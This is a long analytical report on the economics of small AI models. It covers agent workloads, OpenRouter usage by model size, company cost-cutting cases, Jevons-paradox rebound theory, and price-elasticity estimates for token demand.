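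Token counts somewhat overstate how much computing agents use, because a provider can store the processed history and reuse it at the next step with little computing. Borri and colleagues found that this stored input had grown to between two-fifths and one-half of all tokens. If half of the coding tokens in the example needed almost no computing, the small models' share would be 42 per cent, still only about half of their share of requests.

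### Small models inside agents

The ceiling on *s* would be much higher if small models could take over the agents' own steps. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, a paper by Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia, argues that they can. Most of an agent's calls to its model are for narrow, repetitive outputs, such as a command in a fixed format, a short summary or a piece of standard code. A small model fine-tuned on one format can produce it reliably, and the agent can still call a large model for open-ended reasoning. The paper estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

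They also estimated the share of model calls in three open-source agents that specialised small models could handle: about 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates the roles in a software company; 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. In MetaGPT, small models would write routine code and fill in templates, while a large model would keep the system design and the harder debugging. The researchers based these estimates on their judgement of what each agent needs its model to do. They did not test them by replacing the models and running the agents again.

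The paper by Belcak and colleagues addresses two main objections. The first is that a larger model understands language better even on a narrow task, so a small model of the same generation will always do worse. They reply that developers can fine-tune a small model for the task, choose a design that suits its size, or let it use more tokens for reasoning. They also argue that an agent breaks a complex problem into parts simple enough for a small model. The second objection is that a large central service can pool requests from many customers and keep its chips busy, which may make a general model cheaper than many underused small ones. They consider this view valid and say that the cheaper option depends on the case. Patil's later measurements of lightly used chips support the second objection for firms with little traffic.

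Small errors also add up over many steps. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a 20-step task about 67 per cent of the time. At 99.5 per cent per step, it finishes about 90 per cent of the time. A small model that looks almost as good as a large one on single steps may therefore fail far more often on whole tasks, unless the agent checks its work. Agents often check, for example by running the code they have written.

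The estimates of 40 to 70 per cent are also shares of calls, and calls differ in length. The planning and debugging calls that would stay with the large model tend to include long histories, so the share of computing that could move to small models is probably lower than the share of calls.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of agents on 165 general-assistant tasks and 80 command-line tasks. The best model, the open-weight MiniMax-M2.5, completed 16.4 per cent of the assistant tasks and 39.7 per cent of the command-line tasks on a server with eight H100s. On an M4 Max, a laptop-class chip, it scored about 2 percentage points lower on each and took about 11 times as long. The M4 Max did better per watt because it draws so little power, but the server produced 2.4 to 3 times as many correct answers per unit of energy. The test included no closed frontier model, so it compares machines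 more than it measures how much agent work small models could take over.

### Use by model size

Most model developers and hosts don't publish traffic by model size, so it is hard to know which sizes buyers use. OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, is the main exception. Aubakirova and colleagues divided its open-weight models into small (fewer than 15 billion parameters), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large (70 billion or more). In the year to November 2025, small models' share of open-model tokens fell while medium and large models gained, even though developers kept releasing small models. By the end of that period, open models of all sizes handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, so small open models' share of all tokens was lower than their share of open-model tokens.

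This apparent move away from small models is based on size classes that count stored parameters. The classes put gpt-oss-120b among the large models and gpt-oss-20b among the medium ones, although both have few enough active parameters to count as small by computing needs. Some of the shift to "large" models may therefore have reduced computing per token.

OpenRouter's data also exclude models that firms run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that small models are the ones users most often host themselves, and that total use of them may have grown even as their share of the marketplace fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a blog post from the AI company Mozilla.ai, makes a similar criticism, noting that developers design models of this size to run efficiently. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much use the data miss.

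Newer figures show the same pattern. The investor Tunguz, in *yeltsin in the ai aisle*, a blog post from mid-2026, gives the average daily tokens for several models on OpenRouter:

| Model | Developer | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | Zhipu | 495 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 199.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 71.3 billion |
| Gemma 4 26B | Google | 50 billion |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 0.09 billion |

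A year after its release, gpt-oss-120b still had about a third of the traffic of Opus 4.8, so there is lasting demand for a model that is cheap to run. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token, had almost no traffic. GLM 5.2, the leading open model, is probably well above the limit for a small model, since GLM-4.7, an earlier model in the same series, has 32 billion active parameters. If GLM 5.2 has as many, it did about 44 times as much arithmetic as gpt-oss-120b while processing seven times as many tokens.

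Open models as a group have grown much faster than small ones. In June 2026, Tunguz put them at 69.1 per cent of the OpenRouter tokens that he could assign to a named open or closed model, roughly double their share at the end of 2025. He credits launches by Chinese developers such as MiniMax, Moonshot and Alibaba, several of whose best-known models are very large. Borri and colleagues also found that the price paid per agent token fell as volume grew. They link this to stored input and to providers sending agents' requests to cheaper models. Both findings show a move to cheaper models, but neither includes a figure for smaller ones. OpenRouter warns that its token rankings don't measure users or spending, and that some models use more tokens than others for the same text.

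### What companies have switched to

Company cases were common in the press by the summer of 2026. On 24 July, the Wall Street Journal reported that American businesses were trying to stop overspending on AI models, after some had treated high token use as a sign of progress. 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the report, retells its main examples.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had AI build a web browser from scratch. The job cost slightly more than $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. With Cursor's own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 together, it cost $1,339, about 7.5 times less. Composer is built for programming, so this is an example of a specialised model taking over work from a general one. But it doesn't show that Composer is small, and a frontier model still did part of the job. The comparison also comes from Cursor, which sells Composer, and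 covers only one project.

Harvey, a start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers, routes everyday tasks to GLM-5.2 and gives it a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, the system calls Anthropic's Fable 5 to take over. This needs no separate router, but it relies on GLM-5.2 identifying the tasks it can't handle, and Harvey pays for both models on hard tasks. Harvey has moved routine work to a cheaper open-weight model, though probably not a small one, judging by the size of GLM-4.7.

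Hex, a data-analysis company, said that about half of its customers had added Moonshot's Kimi models to their work within two weeks. These customers quickly took up cheaper open models, but again there is no sign that they moved to smaller ones. Kimi K2, released in 2025, already had 32 billion active parameters. Zoom, the video-call company, is closer to the pattern that Belcak and colleagues describe. It has fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama models for three years and now combines open models with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. 凤凰网 reports large savings at Zoom but doesn't give the amount or the size of the models.

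Some of the savings involve no change in computing, because free tokens take as much chip time as full-price ones. Pylon, which sells AI customer service, had received about $1.6 million of free tokens from one AI supplier since the start of the year.

机器之心 reported that AT&T plans to shift to open models, but this example has the same limitation as the Hex one. If AT&T moved a task from a closed frontier model to an open one with a similar number of active parameters, its bill would fall but the demand for chips would hardly change.

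### What surveys ask

Surveys cover more companies, but they ask mostly about costs and locations. Cloudera, which sells data and AI software, commissioned a survey of 1,500 IT leaders in September 2026. CBINEWS's *AI规模化困局* (2026) reports that 89 per cent had limited or redesigned some AI uses as token consumption grew, and that 45 per cent had moved AI work because of higher or less predictable costs. Kelly's *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (2026) put the 89 per cent under a headline about companies scaling back AI. But some respondents may only have redesigned a use, for instance by shortening its instructions or changing its model.

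None of those answers measures a switch to small models. A company that limits a use of AI reduces computing without moving any work, and moving work can mean changing cloud provider. In an earlier Cloudera survey, from June 2026, 66 per cent of respondents had moved some AI work from public clouds to private clouds or their own machines within a year, according to CBINEWS's *Cloudera 最新报告* (2026). That is a change of location, and the model may have stayed the same. Cloudera also has an interest in the result, since it sells software for running AI in several places.

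A July survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) found that most senior leaders in the US were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, and that many were developing their own software. This also shows pressure to spend less, but not whether companies respond by using smaller models, cheaper large ones or less AI.

How fast work moves depends on governance and redesign as well as cost. Tredger (2026), in *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, reports that 75 per cent of Cloudera's 525 respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa named governance as a barrier to wider use, while 45 per cent named the cost of tokens and inference. Before each new use, staff have to approve its data sources, decide who may read the results and agree how to handle mistakes. A firm that replaces one general model with ten specialised ones could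 have ten models to test and approve. In the survey's worldwide results, 58 per cent of respondents said that moving a workload required moderate or major redesign.

Gartner, a market research company, forecast in April 2025 that by 2027 organisations would use small, task-specific models at least three times as much as large general ones. This is the best-known prediction about small models, but it is also hard to convert into an amount of computing. The OpenRouter data show no such ratio, although small models that firms host themselves could explain some of the difference.

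Even if the forecast came true, total computing could rise or fall. Suppose that each small model needs 4 per cent of the arithmetic of the large one, as it would if they had 8 billion and 200 billion active parameters. If small models took over three-quarters of the existing work, the arithmetic needed to answer requests would fall by 72 per cent. If large models kept all their work and small ones did three times as much new work, it would rise by 12 per cent. In both cases, small models would be used three times as much as large ones.

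## When does more efficient AI raise total computing, and when does it lower it?

Small models can take over existing work or add new work, and how much new work appears depends largely on how buyers respond to lower prices. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by 1 per cent, written here as a positive number. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1 per cent price cut raises use by 0.5 per cent.

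That extra use cancels part of the saving from greater efficiency, an effect called rebound. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A better design should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If lower running costs lead to 1 kilowatt-hour of extra use, the saving is only 9 and the rebound is 10 per cent. When rebound exceeds 100 per cent, total use of the resource rises, which is the Jevons effect.

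### From coal to growth theory

William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's total use of coal. Many people at the time feared that the country would run out of cheap coal, and some hoped that greater efficiency would make it last. Jevons wrote that when a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, the iron trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the efficiency gains save. Growth in one industry also stimulates others that burn coal.

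Jevons made an exception for households, which burned about a third of the coal. He expected most of what they saved to be left for later generations. His main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early design lost so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it burned hardly any coal. In less than a century from 1769, engineers made steam engines ten to fifteen times more efficient. Steam power spread to mines, waterworks and factories as the greater efficiency opened up uses that had been unprofitable.

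The argument returned in the 1980s. Daniel Khazzoom pointed out that California's efficiency standards for household appliances did not account for rebound, and Leonard Brookes, then chief economist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued that greater efficiency would raise energy demand across the whole economy. In 1992 Harry Saunders named this hypothesis the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and showed that standard growth theory supports it under a wide range of assumptions. In his models, as energy becomes more productive, firms use more of it in place of labour and machinery, and the economy also grows.

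In one formula, from Stern's *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?* (2020), short-run rebound equals the elasticity of substitution divided by one minus energy's share of costs. The elasticity measures how much firms change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. If it is 0.7 and energy makes up 10 per cent of costs, rebound is 78 per cent in the short run, rising to about 83 per cent in the long run as firms invest more. With the same cost share, a short-run Jevons effect requires an elasticity above 0.9.

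According to *The Energy Rebound Battle* in Issues in Science and Technology, Saunders tried several versions of his model, and the outcome always depended on how easily energy could replace labour, capital and materials. Gillingham and colleagues object that such models can produce almost any result, because a model that combines inputs in fixed proportions has no rebound. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, also found theoretical and empirical weaknesses in Brookes and Saunders's case. Borenstein (2014), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, calculated that rebound for cars and lighting was probably substantial but unlikely to exceed 100 per cent. The history of coal is therefore a poor basis for predicting what will happen with AI, though the theory is useful for deciding what to measure.

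### The basic result

Suppose that the price of a task equals the cost of its computing, that the price of computing itself stays the same, and that demand has a constant elasticity, ε. A new model then does the task with *k* times less computing, so the price falls to 1/*k* of its old level. Use grows by a factor *g*:

*g* = *k*<sup>ε</sup>

Each task now needs 1/*k* as much computing as before, so:

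new total ÷ old total = *g* ÷ *k* = *k*<sup>ε − 1</sup>

Total computing rises if the elasticity ε is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1, because the extra use then cancels the saving. Demirer and colleagues derive the same condition from spending. In a competitive market where price equals cost, all customer spending goes on computing, and a fall in cost raises total spending only if ε is above 1.

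For a small gain in efficiency, the rebound is roughly equal to the elasticity, so an elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of about 50 per cent. This rule fails for large gains. If a model needs a tenth of the computing and the elasticity is 0.5, use rises to 3.2 times its old level. Total computing then falls by 68 per cent, instead of the 90 per cent it would have fallen if use had not changed, so the rebound is only 24 per cent.

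Only some work will move to small models. If the work that moves originally took a share *s* of all computing, then:

new total ÷ old total = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *k*<sup>ε − 1</sup>

The table gives the result when half of the original computing moves. The main worked example for a single task had a roughly threefold saving. A tenfold saving is harder to achieve but shows the effect more clearly.

| Elasticity | Total with a 3-fold saving | Total with a 10-fold saving |
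|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 2.08 |

A better small model therefore cuts total computing further if demand is inelastic and raises it further if demand is elastic.

Using one average elasticity for all tasks can also mislead. Suppose that the half of computing that moves serves two equally large groups of tasks, one with an elasticity of 0.5 and the other with 1.5. The average is 1, which suggests no change. With a tenfold saving, however, computing for the inelastic tasks shrinks from 0.25 to 0.08 of the original total, while computing for the elastic ones grows from 0.25 to 0.79. The total rises to 1.37, and it could still rise if the elastic tasks were the smaller group.

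### When computing is only part of the cost

Most business tasks also take staff time, which makes a Jevons effect harder to reach. Let θ be computing's share of the full cost of a task, and let ρ be the fraction of a fall in cost that reaches the price. If the computing per task falls by 1 per cent, the full cost falls by θ per cent, the price falls by θ × ρ per cent and use grows by ε × θ × ρ per cent. Total computing rises only if use grows by more than 1 per cent, so the condition is:

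ε × θ × ρ > 1

An insurer might use a model to draft replies to claims, with each reply taking 10 cents of computing and 90 cents' worth of an employee's time to check. Computing's share of the full cost, θ, is then 0.1, so even if the whole saving reaches the price, elasticity has to exceed 10 for computing to rise. If elasticity is 1.5 and a new model needs a tenth of the computing per reply, the full cost falls from $1 to 91 cents, the insurer uses the system 15 per cent more, and total computing falls by 88 per cent. If computing had been the only cost, total computing would have more than tripled.

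The fraction of the saving that is passed on, ρ, depends on who runs the model. A firm that runs a small model itself keeps the full saving. Companies that host open-weight models compete on price, so much of their saving should reach customers. A company that sells a closed model passes on little if it holds its price steady. If only half of the saving reaches the price, the elasticity needed for a Jevons effect doubles.

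The condition also becomes harder to meet as efficiency improves, because computing makes up a smaller share of the cost. For example, if a task's cost is half computing and half staff time, the elasticity is 3 and the whole saving is passed on, ε × θ × ρ starts at 1.5, so a small efficiency gain raises total computing. After a tenfold gain, the task costs 55 per cent of its original price and people use it six times as much, but total computing is 40 per cent lower than at the start.

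Mistakes add to the full cost too. *The Headless Firm* (2026), which considers how AI agents change companies, puts the cost of a task done by an agent at its computing plus the expected cost of errors, and treats the cost of errors as a limit on how cheap such work can become. If a small model saves 4 cents of computing but raises the chance of a $20 mistake by 0.2 percentage points, the task costs as much as before, so there is no reason to use the model more.

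*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that evaluate work, such as TypeSafe's Jev, whose name refers to Jevons. The paper argues that the relevant cost is that of a usable evaluation within a company's workflow, including integration and review. Cheaper inference may add little use where integration and review make up most of that cost, where the law limits automation, or where the company has little else to evaluate.

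All of this takes the staff time per task as fixed. If cheap computing lets the insurer replace human checks with automated ones, computing can rise even though few more customers make claims. The standard formula for an input's demand elasticity allows for this. With the whole saving passed on, computing rises if:

θ × ε + (1 − θ) × τ > 1

Here τ is the elasticity of substitution between computing and staff time. In the insurer's case, with θ at 0.1 and ε at 1.5, computing rises if τ exceeds about 0.94. This is Saunders's argument applied to AI, and it makes a stronger case for a Jevons effect than the demand for finished tasks alone. The argument depends on automated checks being good enough for firms to stop paying for human ones.

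### When chips are scarce

The calculations so far assume that buyers can get as much computing as they want at an unchanged price. In the short run they cannot, because new data centres take years to build. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* quotes the chief executives of Alphabet and Amazon saying in mid-2026 that demand exceeded what they could supply. Amazon's Andy Jassy expected the shortage to continue in 2027.

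Let σ be the supply elasticity, the percentage increase in available computing when its price rises by 1 per cent, and let *w* be the price of a unit of computing relative to its old level. If all the work moves to the more efficient model, buyers want *w*<sup>−ε</sup> × *k*<sup>ε − 1</sup> units and suppliers offer *w*<sup>σ</sup>. The market balances when:

price of computing = *k*<sup>(ε − 1) ÷ (σ + ε)</sup>

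total computing = *k*<sup>σ(ε − 1) ÷ (σ + ε)</sup>

If σ is zero, total computing stays fixed and only its price changes. The next table shows the effect of a tenfold efficiency gain, with every value before the gain set to 1.

| Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Price of computing | Total computing | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
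| 0.5 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 2.05 | 1.07 | 2.21 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.39 | 1.93 | 2.68 |
| 1.5 | Unlimited | 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

When supply barely responds, the number of busy chips is a poor measure of demand. In the top row of the table, total computing falls by only 17 per cent while spending on it falls by 88 per cent. Owners of existing chips have reason to keep them running as long as they earn more than the cost of electricity and upkeep. Actual prices would probably fall more slowly than in the table, because many buyers have signed long contracts.

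Gillingham and colleagues describe the same process in the oil market. When some drivers save fuel, the oil price falls and others buy more. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and a supply elasticity of 1, this price effect cancels about 30 per cent of the saving. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, it cancels up to 76 per cent. It can never cancel more than 100 per cent, so it cannot produce a Jevons effect by itself. In a chip shortage, other customers would quickly take most of the capacity that small models free. That would look like a strong rebound, but those customers could have already been waiting for capacity.

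Better chips can also raise the amount of computing people use while lowering what they spend on it. Suppose elasticity is 0.8 and new chips do twice as much computing per dollar. People then use 1.74 times as much computing but spend 13 per cent less on it. If a smaller model had halved the computing per task instead, both computing and spending would have fallen by 13 per cent. Growth in the number of calculations that the world's chips perform does not prove that demand is elastic, because cheaper chips would raise that number at any elasticity above zero.

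### Does demand for AI have a limit?

Whether elasticity stays above 1 as prices fall depends on what people would do with almost unlimited cheap AI. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that demand has no natural limit. Demand for earlier kinds of computing, such as web search and video streaming, grew more slowly as markets matured and people ran out of time to use them. Reasoning models can use extra computing to improve their answers by writing out longer chains of steps, exploring several approaches and discarding the bad ones, or checking and correcting their own work. Training has fewer limits too, because a model can learn from problems that it generates and marks itself, whereas earlier models depended on a finite supply of human text. Even if hardware became another 10 times more efficient and software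 1,000 times, Wiesner and colleagues expect that developers would put the gains into deeper reasoning and wider use.

Cheaper AI also makes new kinds of work worthwhile, as better steam engines did. A company might have a model read every contract it has signed, or test every change to its software in hundreds of ways. No employee has to read most of the output, so human attention need not limit such work. For this reason, *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a study of cryptocurrencies whose miners run AI calculations, assumes, without measuring it, that demand for AI inference will be elastic.

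The lack of a limit does not by itself imply a Jevons effect. Wiesner and colleagues say that performance keeps improving with exponential increases in computing, so each further step takes several times as much computing as the one before. Suppose that every doubling of computing adds a dollar's worth of quality to an answer. A buyer who adds computing until another cent spent adds only a cent's worth of quality will spend about $1.44 per answer, whatever computing costs. If models become twice as efficient, the buyer gets twice as much reasoning for the same $1.44 and total computing stays the same, which means that elasticity is exactly 1. Total computing rises only if lower prices lead buyers to spend more, for example because an answer becomes reliable enough to use without human checks, or because people start asking new questions.

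However, many routine tasks are needed only a limited number of times, even if they become cheaper. An online shop gets only so many questions about missing parcels, and a company needs to sort each incoming message only once. When people have to read the output, their time also limits demand, because a manager who already leaves half the reports she receives unread gains nothing from ten times as many.

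Not every buyer wants a better answer. Demirer and colleagues compared the models that people used for different purposes on OpenRouter in late 2025. The average ability score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation, while the best model scored above 0.7. Users paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results). Better models were available for translation, but most users did not think them worth the extra cost. As such tasks get cheaper, buyers may keep the saving rather than spend it on better models.

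A ceiling on demand can reverse the result even when demand is very elastic at first. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) uses a straight-line demand curve to study what happens when cryptocurrency miners replace wasted calculations with useful ones. The mining reward subsidises the useful calculations and lowers their price. In the paper's example, where elasticity starts at 3, a price fall of one sixth raises demand for useful calculations by half, and total electricity use rises by 20 per cent even though the wasteful mining has stopped.

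On the same demand curve, people would use only four times as much of the work even if it were free. If AI models could do 1.5 times as many tasks with the same computing, total computing would rise by 33 per cent. With a threefold gain in efficiency, it would return to its original level, and with a tenfold gain it would be 63 per cent lower. If elasticity had stayed at 3 throughout, a tenfold gain would have raised total computing a hundredfold. An elasticity measured from small price changes is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of very large ones.

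Demand is most likely to reach a ceiling for the routine tasks that small specialised models can most easily take over. It is probably less elastic for these tasks than for AI use as a whole, so the computing they need is more likely to fall. But the money saved can raise computing elsewhere. Suppose a firm spends $100 on AI and saves $45 by moving half of the work to small models at a tenth of the cost. If its AI budget is fixed and it spends the $45 on harder work for large models, its total computing stays about the same, provided a dollar buys the same amount of computing in each case. The rebound is then 100 per cent, even though the firm does no more routine work than before.

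### Growth that would have happened anyway

Use of a new technology usually grows for reasons besides price. *The Coal Question* reports that Scottish ironmakers cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third, but their total coal use rose tenfold, so output must have grown about thirtyfold. If efficiency had caused all of that growth and coal had been the only cost of making iron, the elasticity would have been about 3.1, which is very high. Railways, a growing population and new uses for iron probably explain much of the increase. Jevons quoted a writer who attributed the growth of the iron trade only "in some part" to fuel savings.

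The same problem affects the figures cited for a Jevons effect in AI. Fortune (2026) reports a finding by the consulting firm Bain that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number consumed grew by 450 per cent, to 5.5 times its earlier level. If the lower cost caused all of the growth, elasticity would be about 2.5, a strong Jevons effect. But models also became more capable that year, and more companies began to use them. If use would have grown to 2.75 times its earlier level at the old prices, the price cut accounts for only a doubling, and elasticity is 1. If use would have quadrupled anyway, elasticity is about 0.5, and the rebound is only about 40 per cent.

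The effect of small models is the difference between total computing and what it would have been without them, not the change from last year's level. Suppose that AI computing would have tripled over some period, but half of it moves to small models that need a tenth of the computing, and demand has an elasticity of 0.5. Total computing still doubles, so chip sales could look healthy throughout. But the total is a third lower than it would have been, and a company that built data centres for a tripling would have too many.

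## What do market data and past episodes show about demand?

Economists try to separate the effect of price from growth that would have happened anyway by looking for price differences that reflect neither quality nor the general spread of AI. Open-weight models have such differences because many companies host the same model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used these differences in 2025 data from OpenRouter to estimate how strongly buyers respond to the price of a token.

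### Several sellers of the same model

Their data set has 32,539 observations. Each records the price and the number of tokens for one open-weight model at one host on one day, along with the host's speed, the delay before its first token and the longest input it accepts. The researchers left out closed models because the few companies that sell them charge almost identical prices.

There are three estimates, each with more controls than the last. The first compares all models and hosts on the same day and gives an elasticity of 0.55. That is probably too low, because more expensive models tend to be better and so attract more use than their price alone would suggest. The second compares only hosts of the same model and gives 1.08. A cheap host might still be more reliable or better known than its rivals, so the third also controls for each host's usual sales of each model and for that model's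 total demand each day. It therefore measures the effect of a host changing its price relative to its rivals, and gives an elasticity of 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

The elasticity of 1.11 is for a single seller, which also wins customers from its rivals when it cuts its price. It is only just above 1, the level at which more efficient AI starts to raise total computing in the simplest case, so the elasticity of the whole market could be below 1. Suppose three hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 million more, of which 9 million come from the other two and 2 million are new use. If all three had made the same cut, customers would have had no reason to switch, and each host would have gained only about 2 million. The single seller's elasticity is 1.1, while the elasticity for the model as a whole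 is 0.2. The split between 9 and 2 is invented, but any switching between hosts raises the seller's elasticity above the market's, and switching between models widens the gap further.

Some of the measured response to price may come from OpenRouter's software rather than from buyers. Customers can let the software choose a host, and it takes price into account, so a host that cuts its price can gain traffic without any customer deciding to switch.

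Demirer and colleagues therefore read their results as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms take time to decide whether to use AI and how much. A price change that lasts a few weeks may have little effect on those decisions, even if years of falling prices lead to much more use. They note that the huge growth in token use fits this explanation, though that growth might also have had little to do with price.

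In 2026 three of the four authors published a revised version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. The working paper's abstract had reported "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects", but none of the four findings in the new abstract is about elasticity. Demirer and colleagues keep the findings on falling prices and cheap open models, and add a comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies. The new abstract names only OpenRouter as a data source, while the working paper also used Microsoft's Azure cloud. The change of emphasis doesn't withdraw the estimates, but it does suggest caution about a result that the authors had called preliminary. In a passage of the new version reproduced by asator, in *KI ist anders*, they write that the applications that turn AI models into usable products are still at an early stage, except in a few industries. If so, much of the long-run demand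 that cheaper tokens could create may not exist yet, and estimates from 2025 could not have measured it.

### Other estimates from the same marketplace

OpenRouter's own researchers, Aubakirova and colleagues, reached a much lower figure. They concluded that demand is inelastic overall, with some signs of a Jevons effect among very cheap models. BestHub's *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs*, a summary of their report, says that a 10 per cent price cut raises use by 0.5 to 0.7 per cent. At that elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07, even a tenfold fall in price would raise use by less than a fifth.

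This figure comes from comparing different models, a weakness that Demirer and colleagues found in their first version. A cheap model with 7 billion parameters may have little traffic because it can't do the work buyers want done, so its low use is weak evidence of how demand would respond if a good model became cheaper. When Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same model instead, their estimate of elasticity roughly doubled.

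Borri and colleagues used OpenRouter's internal records to repeat all three versions of the estimate with more than 52,000 observations up to April 2026.

| Comparison | Demirer and colleagues | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All open models and hosts on the same day | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Hosts of the same model | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| A host's price changes relative to its rivals | 1.11 | −0.28, not distinguishable from zero |

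The first two rows give similar estimates. In the third, which has the strictest controls, the response to price disappears, and the margin of error rules out an elasticity above about 0.4. One possible reason is that hosts raise their prices when demand is strong and their chips are busy, which would hide the effect of price on demand. Another is that hosts seldom change their prices enough for the effect to show clearly. Whatever the reason, fuller data don't support the estimate that Demirer and colleagues prefer, and the case for an elasticity above 1 is weaker than it looked in 2025.

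In a later study covering a longer period, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated demand for 261 open and closed model versions from weekly OpenRouter data between February 2024 and May 2026. Holding measured ability, speed and several other features fixed, they found a price elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. They warn that this may be too low, because expensive versions can have advantages that no benchmark measures. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the estimate, because a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more revenue while serving fewer tokens by raising its price, and a company trying to maximise profit would do so.

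Ability had a far larger effect than price. In the study's main estimate, raising a version's measured ability by one standard deviation (a measure of how much models vary) multiplies its share of tokens by about 15. At a price elasticity of 0.7, a version would have to cut its price to about one-fiftieth to gain as much. A small model that is slightly too weak for a job will therefore struggle to win the work by charging less.

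All these estimates use data from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily. They don't measure how total use would change if AI became cheaper everywhere, which is the elasticity that matters for total computing demand.

### OpenAI's price cut of July 2026

A large, sudden price change gives a more direct view of demand, and OpenAI made one three weeks after launching its GPT-5.6 models. It cut the price of Luna, the cheapest of the three, by about 80 per cent, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It cut the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent and left the price of Sol, the most capable, unchanged. The new prices took effect on 30 July. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) confirms that the same reductions applied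 in Amazon's cloud. AWS recommends Luna for high-volume jobs such as sorting text and automating customer service. Small specialised models do much the same jobs.

OpenRouter customers also got temporary discounts on Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold in that period and use of Terra rose 5.6-fold, while use of Sol, still at full price, rose only 1.1-fold.

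If the lasting price cuts were the only change, these figures would imply an elasticity of 1.6 for Luna and 7.7 for Terra. The Terra figure is implausibly high, so the temporary discounts were probably much deeper than 20 per cent, which would make the true elasticities lower. The models were also only weeks old, and developers were still switching to them. Sol's small increase suggests that this explains little of the jump, but developers may adopt an expensive model more slowly than a cheap one.

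The more serious problem is that most of the market share OpenAI gained with the discounts came from other developers' models. The episode is therefore mainly a case of switching, like the one host that undercuts two others, and doesn't show that buyers had more work to do. It does show that buyers of routine AI work will move quickly when one seller becomes much cheaper, which matters for how fast work could move to small models.

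Usage after the discounts ended is closer to the long-run response that Demirer and colleagues left open. Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it. OpenRouter also reports that average daily use was higher after the discounts than during them, mostly because of a few very large customers. A low price can evidently lead a developer to build a model into a product, which then keeps using tokens after the price rises. But when a few customers account for most of an increase, a product launch by one of them can look like a response to price.

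OpenAI attributes its price cuts to greater efficiency. The gains listed in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* include software changes that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent and experiments that made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. Even if these two gains do not overlap, together they would lower the cost by only about 30 per cent. The rest of an 80 per cent price cut has to come from other savings or a lower profit margin. OpenAI also writes that meeting demand takes both more computing and more productive computing. This is the company's own expectation, and it has an interest in investors believing it.

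### Cheaper ability and better models

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell roughly a thousandfold in two years. But the average list price of the tokens people used hardly changed during 2025, staying near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

The two findings are consistent because buyers kept moving to better models. On an index of test results, the ability of the model behind the median token rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. According to the journal version of the study, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, firms upgrade as prices fall instead of buying the same ability for less. Most still use models below the frontier. At the end of 2025, the index stood at about 0.6 for the model behind the 90th-percentile token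 and at more than 0.7 for the best model on sale.

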